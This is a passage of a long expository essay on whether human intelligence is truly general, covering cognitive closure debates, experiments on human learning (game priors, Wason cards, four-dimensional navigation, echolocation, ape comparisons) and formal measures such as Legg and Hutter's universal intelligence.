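### Theories that make no intuitive sense

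Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. A mind may be unable to form the true theory of something. Or it may have the true theory and find that the theory makes no intuitive sense. They describe four possible situations:

| Can the mind form the true theory? | Does it have a theory that makes sense to it? | Example |
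|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People and the germ theory of disease |
| Yes | No | People and quantum mechanics |
| No | Yes, but a false one | People and consciousness, if McGinn is right and they accept a theory anyway |
| No | No | Monkeys and electrons |

McGinn claims that people can't form the true theory of consciousness. According to Vlerick and Boudry, his evidence is that the problem bewilders people, which could equally mean that people can form the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry also object that he hardly considers the findings of neuroscience.

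Quantum mechanics shows how well a theory can work without making intuitive sense. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes. Physicists give each route a number called an amplitude. In the simplest cases, they add the two numbers and square the result:

probability of arriving = (amplitude of route 1 + amplitude of route 2)²

If both amplitudes are 0.5 and only one route is open, the particle arrives 0.5² = 25% of the time. With both routes open it always arrives, because (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. But if the amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel and the particle never arrives, although it would arrive 25% of the time with only one route open.

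A teenager can do this sum, and experiments confirm the results. Picturing what the particle does is harder. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, and Boudry and colleagues report that physicists don't even try to agree on one true picture of a quantum state.

He may have been too pessimistic. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts develop a feel for the subject and can often tell what sort of answer to expect before they calculate it. Experts also borrow from things they can picture, such as waves on water. It also once seemed absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible creatures can kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space, but people got used to these ideas.

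An unintuitive theory is not evidence that a subject is closed to people if they can use the theory to explain and predict. Physicists can explain that the particle never arrives because the amplitudes cancel. A harder case would be a correct theory so long and complicated that only a computer could use it. Vlerick and Boudry would say that people had access to the subject. McGinn could say that people were still closed to it, since his definition covers theories they cannot understand as well as theories they cannot form. But this claim is much weaker than saying that the theory is inaccessible.

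### What tools and other people add

Arguments that some subjects are permanently closed to human understanding usually concern one unaided brain, and Boudry and colleagues think this misses the point. Scientists model the climate with computers because none of them could do it in their head. Probably no single physicist knows every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, but physicists collectively do.

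In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The prediction would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

But if the aliens had written the same report about chimpanzees, it would have been right so far. The story is a reason not to infer what a mind can learn from what it evolved to do, but it doesn't show that people can learn everything. Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas may stay out of reach. They expect that near any limit, each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never become impossible.

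They also put the burden of proof on their opponents, who must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people any closer to an answer. This is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who wrote in 2000 that human intelligence "will never unravel" the mystery (Closer To Truth, *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*). It is too much to ask of someone who merely thinks closure likely. We can be fairly sure that a dog will never understand tax law, even if we haven't ruled out every device that might help it.

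### Questions that nobody can ask

Dennett's objection applies only to questions that people can ask. If there are questions people cannot ask, people are in the same position as the monkey and would not be puzzled by them.

Wolpert (2022), a physicist known for his work on the No Free Lunch theorems, asks what people could ever discover about things they cannot conceive. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, cannot conceive of a question, and Wolpert asks whether human minds might lack something equally basic. In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, he writes that his dog can fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that people make its food cans from processed rocks, or that machines draw the white lines in the sky.

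Wolpert also argues that human language is badly limited. People express all their science and mathematics in finite strings of symbols, as they do everything else, and he asks whether mathematics has the same limits.

Almost all endless sequences of digits have no finite description, because there are more sequences than descriptions. No rule that a person could write down would generate one of these sequences, so failing to describe one is like failing to learn the patternless functions in LeCun's count. Any mind that has to use finite descriptions would fail too. Wolpert's worry is more serious if some finite mind could use a form of thought that human symbols can't express at all, but nobody can give an example of one.

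Even when nobody can ask a question, people might still observe effects that its answer would explain. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Nobody at the time could have asked how the Sun curves space-time, but astronomers could see that something was wrong, and some searched for a hidden planet. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915.

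If a subject beyond human concepts affected anything people measure, they might notice the effect but describe it wrongly. Such a subject would leave no trace only if it affected nothing measurable or its effects always looked like chance, as with the structure LeCun suspects in the motion of gas molecules.

### Are immunity and development closed?

According to Vlerick and Boudry, a subject is closed to human understanding only if the obstacle to understanding it lies in the mind itself, is permanent in principle, and blocks the true theory completely. The obstacles to understanding the body's processes don't seem to meet any of these conditions.

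To the extent that immune cells assemble their receptors truly at random, no mind could predict the result, so this isn't a limit specific to human minds. Other obstacles do come from human limits, such as our difficulty keeping track of hundreds of interacting genes. McGinn argued that humans can never understand consciousness, but nobody has made a similar argument that these obstacles must last. Biologists already have part of the true theory, since they can explain how B cells improve their antibodies and how the Bicoid gradient helps to divide up a fly embryo. Some part of either subject could still be closed, but nobody has identified one.

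McGinn thinks the body can be understood through science, and he gives the link between the liver and bile as an example of an unmysterious connection. He imagines the manual that God used to make living things, in which the chapter on consciousness is an easy one that comes early and the chapter on mammalian reproduction is among the really difficult ones. He thinks people can come to understand the difficult chapters but not the one on consciousness. On his view, a subject can be very complicated without being closed to human understanding, and an embryo seems to be a good example.

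### What would count as evidence of closure?

Long failure to understand a subject is weak evidence that humans never will. McGinn calls it suggestive but not conclusive, and mentions John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that people would never know what makes matter solid. Physicists can now explain it.

Newton's theory implied that the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky argues that later physicists never made this conceivable. Instead, he says, they lowered their aim from understanding the world to finding theories about it that they could understand.

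Vlerick and Boudry would put this in the second row of their table, because physicists could use the theory whether or not it made sense to them. Einstein's theory also removed the absurdity, since in it changes in gravity spread through space-time at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across a distance. Newton had noticed a real gap in his theory, and other people later filled it, although curved space-time is at least as hard to picture.

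A proof that some subject is closed to human understanding would be better evidence. People can prove some limits on what is possible to work out, as Turing did for computer programs. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* considers whether people could find the limits of their own minds and then set aside the questions beyond them. Boudry and colleagues describe McGinn's attempt to do this. He later proposed that people understand things only by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. He thinks consciousness has a hidden structure that can't be understood this way.

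Boudry and colleagues call McGinn's proposal speculative. They also find it paradoxical, because he has to know a good deal about consciousness to say why nobody can understand it. This need not be a contradiction. Someone can know that none of the keys on a ring fits a lock without having seen the right key. But they must have tried every key, and McGinn cannot do the same with concepts, because psychologists have no complete list of the ones people could form.

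The remaining possibility is that evidence of a permanent limit could come from another mind that understands what humans cannot. We know that rats cannot learn prime-number mazes because we understand prime numbers and can watch the training fail. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert ends his essay by considering contact with alien intelligence, or a "hyper-computer" built to investigate what its makers cannot comprehend.

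Correct answers from another mind would not be enough to show that a subject is permanently closed to people, who might just need time to understand them. For example, mathematicians have had only weeks to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, so they may need longer. The evidence would be stronger if the other mind could teach its theory to similar minds but never to people, even in small steps and with every available tool. People would also have to understand other theories of the same length, to show that length was not the problem.

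Chomsky thinks researchers can begin to find the boundary of human understanding through experiments, without help from a superior mind, by working out which concepts and ways of reasoning are innate. They can already train people on different kinds of rules and see which ones they never learn, as others have done with rats.

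## What do experiments show about the range of problems people can learn?

Several experiments have come close to what Chomsky proposes. Researchers have altered easy problems until people struggled with them, and trained people on problems that none of their ancestors faced.

### A video game without familiar clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on their existing assumptions about the world. The researchers built a simple game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players used the arrow keys and received no instructions. The researchers then redrew the game in several versions that hid different clues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

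| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which places contain objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so platforms and ladders don't stand out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
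| All these kinds of clue hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version people moved almost at random, and many gave up, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may leave out the people who found the game hardest.

The altered games might simply have been visually harder. To test this, the team made similar changes to a smaller game and gave it to a learning program that knew nothing about keys or ladders. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

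Familiar assumptions can also make people do worse. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, guessed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These results support LeCun's side on one important point, that people learn a new game quickly largely because it resembles things they already know. But people still needed much less practice than the learning program when some of the familiar features were missing. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, while the program needed about 4 million either way.

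Even the hardest version in the table kept some familiar assumptions, since things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the character left. Dubey and colleagues built another version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

### The same logic in two forms

The wording of a problem can matter as much as its appearance. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

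The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Typically only about one person in ten gets it right.

Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar. Each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, cola, 22 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three quarters of participants solved a version of this problem.

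The two puzzles have the same logical form, so someone who used only logic would find them equally easy. The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that people have an evolved ability to catch cheats, which only the second puzzle engages. Other psychologists think people learn general ways of reasoning about permission, or that the bar scene makes it clearer what would break the rule. On any of these explanations, human reasoning depends on content, but people can still learn the abstract version. Someone who has understood why the answer is A and 7 can solve the same puzzle with other letters and numbers.

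The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this point more broadly in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He writes that people can solve many problems presented in easily understood formats that suit human learning. But he thinks people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do.

Wei Dai replied in the comments that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. He added that people have learned hundreds or thousands of specialities, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution produced no specialists. Armstrong granted that humans are extremely successful, but suggested that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot.

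Dai is right that the random machine is an unfair test, for much the same reason that LeCun's patternless functions are. Armstrong's remark about formats is harder to dismiss. Another commenter suspected that people can learn a skill only if they can easily map it onto a kind of thinking the brain already does. If so, the range of human learning depends on how far people can extend those kinds of thinking to new skills.

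### Finding the way in four dimensions

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, found that some people could learn to find their way around a four-dimensional space. Few spatial problems are further from ordinary experience. Chollet, however, considers people effectively unable to fit shapes together in four dimensions.

Researchers programmed a virtual corridor with four straight segments and three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right and another went up or down. The third went along a fourth dimension, whose two directions they labelled "hot" and "cold" and marked with red and blue. At the end of the corridor, the player had to point straight back to the start, which was out of sight. Someone who pointed at random would be wrong by 90° on average.

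Five adults practised at home, typically for between 15 minutes and an hour a day over several weeks. The program told them their error after each maze. To tell whether they had really learned to use the fourth dimension, the researchers worked out how well someone could do without it. Such a player could ignore the first segment and point to the beginning of the second. If all four segments are one unit long, the error is:

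tan(error) = 1 / √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1/√3, so error = 30°

The segments in the mazes varied in length, and a simulated player who followed this strategy perfectly had an average error of 28°. Four of the five people beat that in their last ten mazes, with average errors of about 8°, 16°, 16° and 17°. The quickest learner had spent less than two hours in the four-dimensional mazes. The fifth person still had an average error of 28° after 164 mazes, and then stopped.

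The geometry seems to allow a simple trick, although Aflalo and Graziano argue that none could explain these scores because every turn mixes the dimensions. After a left turn, an upward turn and a turn towards hot, the start always lies behind the player, to the left, above and towards hot. A player who remembered the three turns and treated all the segments as equally long would be wrong by only about 12° on average. Three of the successful players did no better than this. Only the one whose error fell to 8° seems to have kept track of the lengths as well.

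Even if the players used only a trick, they had to discover it in a kind of space where nothing has ever lived. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people can adapt only to tasks that mattered in their evolution. But five people are too few to show how common the ability is. Finding the way along a corridor is also a familiar task, even in a new kind of space, so the players may have extended a spatial ability they already had.

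Other research suggests that the skill extends beyond mazes. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed people four-dimensional objects moving in virtual reality, and the viewers could tell which ones kept their shape and which did not.

### New ways to sense the world

Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of a skill that many animals have but humans cannot perform at a high level. But some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021) tested how well other people could learn this.

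Fourteen sighted and 12 blind adults, aged 21 to 79, practised echolocation in 20 sessions over ten weeks. In each session they judged which of two discs was larger and which way a board was tilted. They also found their way through virtual mazes by listening to recorded echoes, and practised for half an hour in real buildings or streets. Anyone with some remaining sight wore a blindfold during the tests.

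| Task | Correct at the start | Correct after training | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the larger disc | 54% | 79% | 50% |
| Judging the tilt of a board | 38% | 69% | 25% |
| Finishing a virtual maze | 62% | 94% | Not applicable |

Between the first and fourteenth sessions, the average time to finish a maze fell from 119 seconds to 48. The researchers then made the task harder. In the last two sessions, the participants also tried mazes they had never heard before and did not do significantly worse in them, so they had apparently learned a skill they could use elsewhere instead of memorising routes. When they had to judge the discs without clicking, they continued to do no better than guessing, so they needed the clicks to do the task.

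The researchers also tested a few blind experts, who had echolocated every day for more than ten years. The experts were better at judging the discs, getting 91% correct at a greater distance, but the sighted learners finished the mazes faster. Three months after the training, all 12 blind participants said they moved around more easily, and ten said they had become more independent. One could tell by clicking whether a kitchen cupboard door was open, and had stopped banging his head on it.

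Adults who had never regularly used echolocation, some of them in their seventies, learned to use it in ten weeks. This doesn't refute Goldfeder and colleagues, because they wrote "at a high level", and a person who can usually tell a large disc from a small one echolocates far less well than a bat that catches moths in the dark. But, as with Carlsen's chess, this concerns how well people do a task, not how many kinds of task they can do.

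Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, report that the training did not make blind people better at locating sounds in general. Echolocation also relies on hearing that people already have, so it is a new use of an inherited ability.

Sensory substitution goes a little further, because it supplies information through a sense that doesn't usually provide it. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair that turned a video camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to use it to recognise objects such as a telephone. Norman and colleagues mention a more recent experiment in which, after only four sessions, blind people became better than sighted people at using a device that turns images into touch. They also cite evidence that older people learn to navigate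 with such devices less well than younger people.

These devices resemble LeCun's imaginary operation on the optic nerve because the brain has to interpret signals that arrive by an unusual route. Glasses that turn the world upside down are a similar test. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* describes people who struggled with such glasses at first but eventually rode bicycles through a city in them. Both changes are milder than LeCun's, because neighbouring points in the scene still produce neighbouring signals. People can therefore adapt to a moved or inverted picture, but LeCun could still be right that they would never adapt to a shuffled one.

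### Toddlers, apes and a chimpanzee's memory

People learn a wider range of skills than other apes do. If this were only because humans have more of some all-purpose ability, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of test. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school.

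In tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. In social tasks, the children got 74% right, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The gap was widest when they had to solve a problem after watching someone else solve it. The children succeeded 86% of the time and the chimpanzees 10%. But 74% of the chimpanzees managed to reach a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children.

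The researchers conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which then let children learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. This supports the specialisation side in one sense, because the advantage that appears first is narrow. But this speciality is unusual because it lets a child learn many other things, such as arithmetic, sailing or the rules of chess. A narrow advantage at age two could therefore lead to a wide range of abilities in adulthood.

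The study can't show how the adults of each species compare, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. The children also did better than the apes at some physical tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, so their advantage wasn't purely social. Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider another possibility, that humans are set apart by an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

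A young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to show that apes can beat adult humans at some mental tasks. Five numerals appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that he was right about 79% of the time, and that all nine people they tested did much worse.

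However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the people had not practised. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people became as accurate as Ayumu after practice. In a later experiment, two people who had practised about as much as Ayumu outperformed him. Matsuzawa has reported similar accuracy from chimpanzees with eight numerals, so the dispute continues, but the original comparison is poor evidence that chimpanzees have a memory that humans lack.

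A person's first attempts show only which problems come easily to them, and they can learn to solve many more with practice. Someone who had tested the echolocation learners on their first day would have concluded that they could barely echolocate.

### Many specialists and one improviser

The experiments so far seem to conflict. People rely heavily on familiar clues, yet some can learn to navigate in four dimensions. Cosmides and her collaborator, the anthropologist John Tooby, have a theory that allows for both.

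*Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* by Cosmides and Tooby distinguishes dedicated intelligence, which solves one set of problems that evolution prepared it for, as a bat's sonar does, from improvisational intelligence, which works out solutions to new problems. They believe that humans have both, and that much of what people think and do comes from many dedicated programs, such as those for learning grammar, navigating, avoiding bad food and judging other people. They say most social scientists have instead assumed that humans became intelligent by replacing their instincts with all-purpose learning.

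On one account, improvisation may have evolved in two steps. First, the mind acquired more dedicated programs, which widened the range of problems it could solve. Second, it acquired ways of controlling how those programs share information, especially information that is true only in certain places or at certain times. For example, a traveller can remember that the shops in one village close at noon without concluding that all shops do.

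Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argues that any program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. He compares these programs to idiot savants, people with one brilliant ability and few others. Combining many programs reduces the range of things the whole mind is stupid about, but never eliminates it. He thinks evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and that others could find relationships in the world that nobody has noticed.

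The princess game fits this well, since the assumption that helps people in most games led them to miss the hidden rewards. The theory also explains how a mind built from specialised parts could be broad, much as an orchestra can perform a great deal of music though each player plays only one instrument. So evidence that the mind has specialised parts, such as the results of Wason's puzzle, does not show that the person is specialised.

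Tooby's law is less convincing as a law. Yudkowsky's coins suggest that a more flexible method may lose only a little accuracy on the problems that suit a narrow one, and Tooby doesn't measure the loss in people. The theory of many programs is also hard to test with studies like these. Its defenders can explain success in a four-dimensional maze by improvisation or by a way-finding program that turned out to be flexible, and failure by the lack of a program for the task. To make a firm prediction, they would have to say in advance which combinations of programs can handle which new problems.

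### Problems that no experimenter can set

None of these experiments could test a problem that humans are unable to conceive, however many people took part. To test people on a problem, a researcher has to describe it, present it in a form that people can perceive and recognise a correct answer. Even the experiments on four-dimensional space tested a subject that mathematicians had understood for more than a century.

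Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of the difficulty. Humans designed and ran their tests, and a different set of tasks could have given different results. They could reduce the problem by basing the tasks on what apes do in the wild, because people can observe apes from outside, but nobody can observe the whole human species that way.

Experiments can only test people on tasks that people can devise. Even if people learned 95% of the tasks in an enormous experiment, we couldn't infer what share of all problems they can learn. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of mistake by imagining someone who fishes using a net with two-inch holes and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Casting the net more times wouldn't correct the mistake, because smaller creatures would still slip through.

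Chomsky's proposal can still reveal rules that people never learn through practice, but only rules that the psychologists themselves understand. They therefore can't find a limit that they share with everyone they test, just as rats could not have designed a prime-number maze.

Researchers could partly avoid this by having a computer generate problems at random, as Armstrong's example suggests. They could ask people to predict the output of short random programs, some of which no person would have thought of. Researchers would still have to choose the programming language and how to display the output. And if people couldn't predict a program's output, and the researchers couldn't see how anyone could, they would not know whether they had found a human blind spot or a problem that, like many questions about Rule 110, has no shortcut for anyone to find.

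## Does being the most general intelligence known make humans general?

Nobody can test humans on every possible problem, so people often argue for human generality by comparing humans with other animals and machines. Humans master more kinds of skills than chimpanzees, rats or chess programs do, and may well have the most general intelligence known.

We can't work out how many kinds of problem people can handle from the fact that they are the most general intelligence known, because that fact alone only compares them with other known intelligences. The tallest person in a room may be a child, who stops being the tallest when a teacher walks in but is no shorter than before. If someone built an AI with broader abilities than ours, humans would no longer be the most general intelligence known, although they could still do everything they did before.

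### What sort of word is "general"?

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), the linguists Kennedy and McNally sort adjectives by the standard something has to meet for the adjective to apply. For "tall" and "expensive", the standard depends on what people are comparing. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but very expensive compared with other things called Pathfinder, such as cars and mountain bikes. Other adjectives have a fixed standard. Any water at all makes a floor wet, and any bump means a road is not, strictly speaking, flat.

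These differences affect what follows from a comparison:

| Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Rod A is longer than rod B | Nothing about whether either rod is long |
| The floor is wetter than the countertop | The floor is wet |
| The floor is drier than the countertop | The countertop is not dry |

If "general" works like "wet", any breadth is enough, so being more general than a chimpanzee makes humans general. But a mouse that can find food and learn a maze would be general too, and few people use the word so loosely. If "general" works like "long", we still need to decide how much breadth is enough. If it works like "dry", only complete breadth is enough, so chimpanzees are not general because humans have more breadth, but we still don't know whether humans are general.

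We can't tell from English usage which of these is right. Kennedy and McNally use "completely" to test whether an adjective has a maximum, because a road can be completely flat but nobody is completely tall. "Completely general" sounds natural, and a single exception shows that a mathematical proof is not general. Yet a general store doesn't have to sell everything. Kennedy and McNally note that one adjective can have several interpretations, and "general" seems to have at least two, "broad enough" and "without exception".

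In 1971, the philosopher Peter Unger used the strict kind of meaning to argue that people know hardly anything. According to Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"* (2013), Unger took "flat" to mean "not at all bumpy". A good enough microscope would find bumps on any table, so no table is really flat. Unger treated "certain" in the same way, and he argued that knowledge requires certainty. He still readily accepted that many of people's beliefs are correct and reasonable.

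An online forum thread, *General intelligence test*, similarly suggests defining general intelligence as having no domains of stupidity. Someone who adopts this definition can treat human generality as Unger treated knowledge, and say that people are good at a great many things but aren't general.

Kennedy and McNally offer a less drastic explanation, which is that people often use strict words loosely. For example, someone might call a large theatre empty when a few people are in it. This is literally false but close enough to the truth for most purposes, though a firefighter searching the building would need a stricter meaning. Similarly, an employer who wants someone able to learn any job in the company can ignore the fact that no applicant can make antibodies on purpose, but that fact matters to someone who wants to know how far human intelligence falls short of what is possible.

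### Ranking four candidates in six domains

It is also hard to say what makes one intelligence more general than another. Suppose there were only six problem domains. The table shows which ones each of four candidates can handle without tools. The table is simplified. For example, the liver shares control of glucose with the pancreas and other organs.

| Domain | A person's conscious thought | A chimpanzee | A liver | Salamander tissue |
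|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tool use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess | Yes | No | No | No |
| Glucose control | No | No | Yes | No |
| Limb regrowth | No | No | No | Yes |

One way to rank the four candidates is by inclusion, placing one above another if it can handle everything the other can and more. The person ranks above the chimpanzee, but we can't rank the person against the liver, because each handles something the other doesn't. Nothing ranks above the liver or the salamander tissue either, so by this method the person isn't the most general of the four.

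Real animals raise the same difficulty. Yampolskiy points out that human abilities don't include all animal abilities. People can't learn to speak animal "languages", for example, even though they can learn chess and animals can't.

Counting domains gives a clearer answer. The person has four, the chimpanzee two, and the liver and the salamander tissue one each. But a simple count treats all domains as equally important. We could instead weight each domain and add up the weights of those a candidate handles. The person scores higher than the chimpanzee whatever positive weights we choose, because the person handles both of the chimpanzee's domains, plus language and chess. The person scores higher than the liver only if navigation, tool use, language and chess together weigh more than glucose control. Someone who thinks staying alive matters most might give glucose control a weight of 5 and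 everything else a weight of 1, which would put the liver ahead of the person by 5 to 4.

Splitting a domain has a similar effect. To regrow a leg, a salamander has to replace bone, muscle, nerves, skin and blood vessels. If each counts as a separate domain, there are ten domains in all, and the salamander tissue handles five of them, while the person handles four.

Most people would still call the person broader, because chess and navigation differ much more than regrowing bone and regrowing muscle do. That seems reasonable, but we would need some way to measure how different two problems are. Even if everyone agreed to use the original count, they would still have to decide whether four domains out of six are enough to be general.

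### Adding up every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't rely on a hand-picked list of domains. They reviewed many psychologists' definitions and summarized them in their own words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts. After each action, the environment gives the agent something to perceive and a reward that measures how well the agent is doing.

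The measure covers every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight on the simpler ones:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*c*) × expected reward in that environment

Here *c* is the number of binary digits in the shortest program that produces the environment, and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a 3-digit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so doing well in the simpler one counts as much as doing equally well in 128 environments with 10-digit programs. The patternless problems that dominated LeCun's count have such long programs that they make almost no difference.

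The weights can produce odd results, though. An environment where the only task is to keep one number steady takes a short program to specify, while one full of people to talk to probably takes a very long one. Suppose glucose control took 10 digits and the person's four domains took 13 each. The liver would score 1/1,024, and the person would score 4 × 1/8,192 = 1/2,048, half as much.

However, the measure favors people in one respect, because it assumes that an agent can perceive and act on its environment. A person in the glucose environment would therefore see a glucose reading and have some way to change the level, as people with diabetes do when they have a sensor and insulin. The person would probably do fairly well, so lacking a natural sense of blood sugar would no longer count against human intelligence.

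Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. It also isn't obvious why Occam's razor, a rule about what to believe, should determine how much credit an agent gets for succeeding at a task.

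No computer can calculate the score exactly, either, so any practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the score is computable only asymptotically, which means a program could get ever closer to the true score but never finish.

### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, could describe a chess environment in a few digits. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can make an enormous difference to the intelligence score. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters, because translating from one language to another adds only a fixed number of digits.

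In one example, only the first action counts. An agent that starts with action A receives the full reward forever, and an agent that starts with anything else receives nothing. We can choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. Every agent that starts with A then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. If a chimpanzee happened to start with A and a person didn't, the chimpanzee would be rated vastly more intelligent. A more elaborate choice of language can put almost any program near the top, including one that does nothing.

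Ranking by inclusion has the same problem. Suppose two agents behave identically for a while and then act differently. Some computable environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing, and another does the reverse. Each agent therefore does better than the other somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent ranks above any other by inclusion. The person ranked clearly above the chimpanzee in the six-domain example only because the example left such environments out.

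Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice. Researchers could insist on a language that is easy to translate into some standard language, but someone would have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier, failed attempt to find a natural choice by mathematics alone. The proof shows that the ranking depends on the choice of language, but not that sensible choices would give different rankings. All ordinary programming languages might still rank people above chimpanzees.

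The same paper also rules out the strictest meaning of "general", which is succeeding in every computable environment. In one such environment the reward is always 0 whatever the agent does, so no agent can succeed there, even with unlimited time and memory.

### Separating breadth from ability

An agent can get a high total score by doing many things fairly well or a few things extremely well, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure generality and capability separately. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

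Let *s*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent completes. Its capability is the area under this curve, and its generality depends on how sharply the curve drops from complete success to complete failure:

capability = ∫ *s*(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2 × ∫ *h* × *s*(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A generalist completes every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A specialist completes every task in half the domains and none in the others, so it completes half the tasks at every level of difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. An assistant that completes every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it has a capability of 1 but is just as general as the generalist.

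On this measure, people are not always more general than machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer systems had to complete series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they failed on some simple series with other kinds of pattern. But in a different set of tasks, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

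People also differ from one another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes, and about 13% of them tended to fail more on easy mazes than on hard ones.

Each of these tests used one type of task, so none of them shows how general people are across tasks as different as language and navigation. Measuring that would require a single scale of difficulty for all the tasks, and the result can depend entirely on the scale. Suppose we rank the six domains by how hard people find them, with glucose control and limb regrowth as the hardest. The person succeeds in the four easiest domains and fails in the two hardest, so the spread is 0 and the person is fully general. Now suppose a biologist ranks glucose control and limb regrowth as the easiest, because tissue can do both without a brain. The same person now fails in the two easiest domains and succeeds in the other four,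 so the spread rises to 4, the most specialised result possible for that capability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues often base their measures of difficulty on the task itself. For the letter series, they estimated the computation needed to find the pattern. But there is no agreed way to compare the difficulty of playing chess with that of regrowing a leg.

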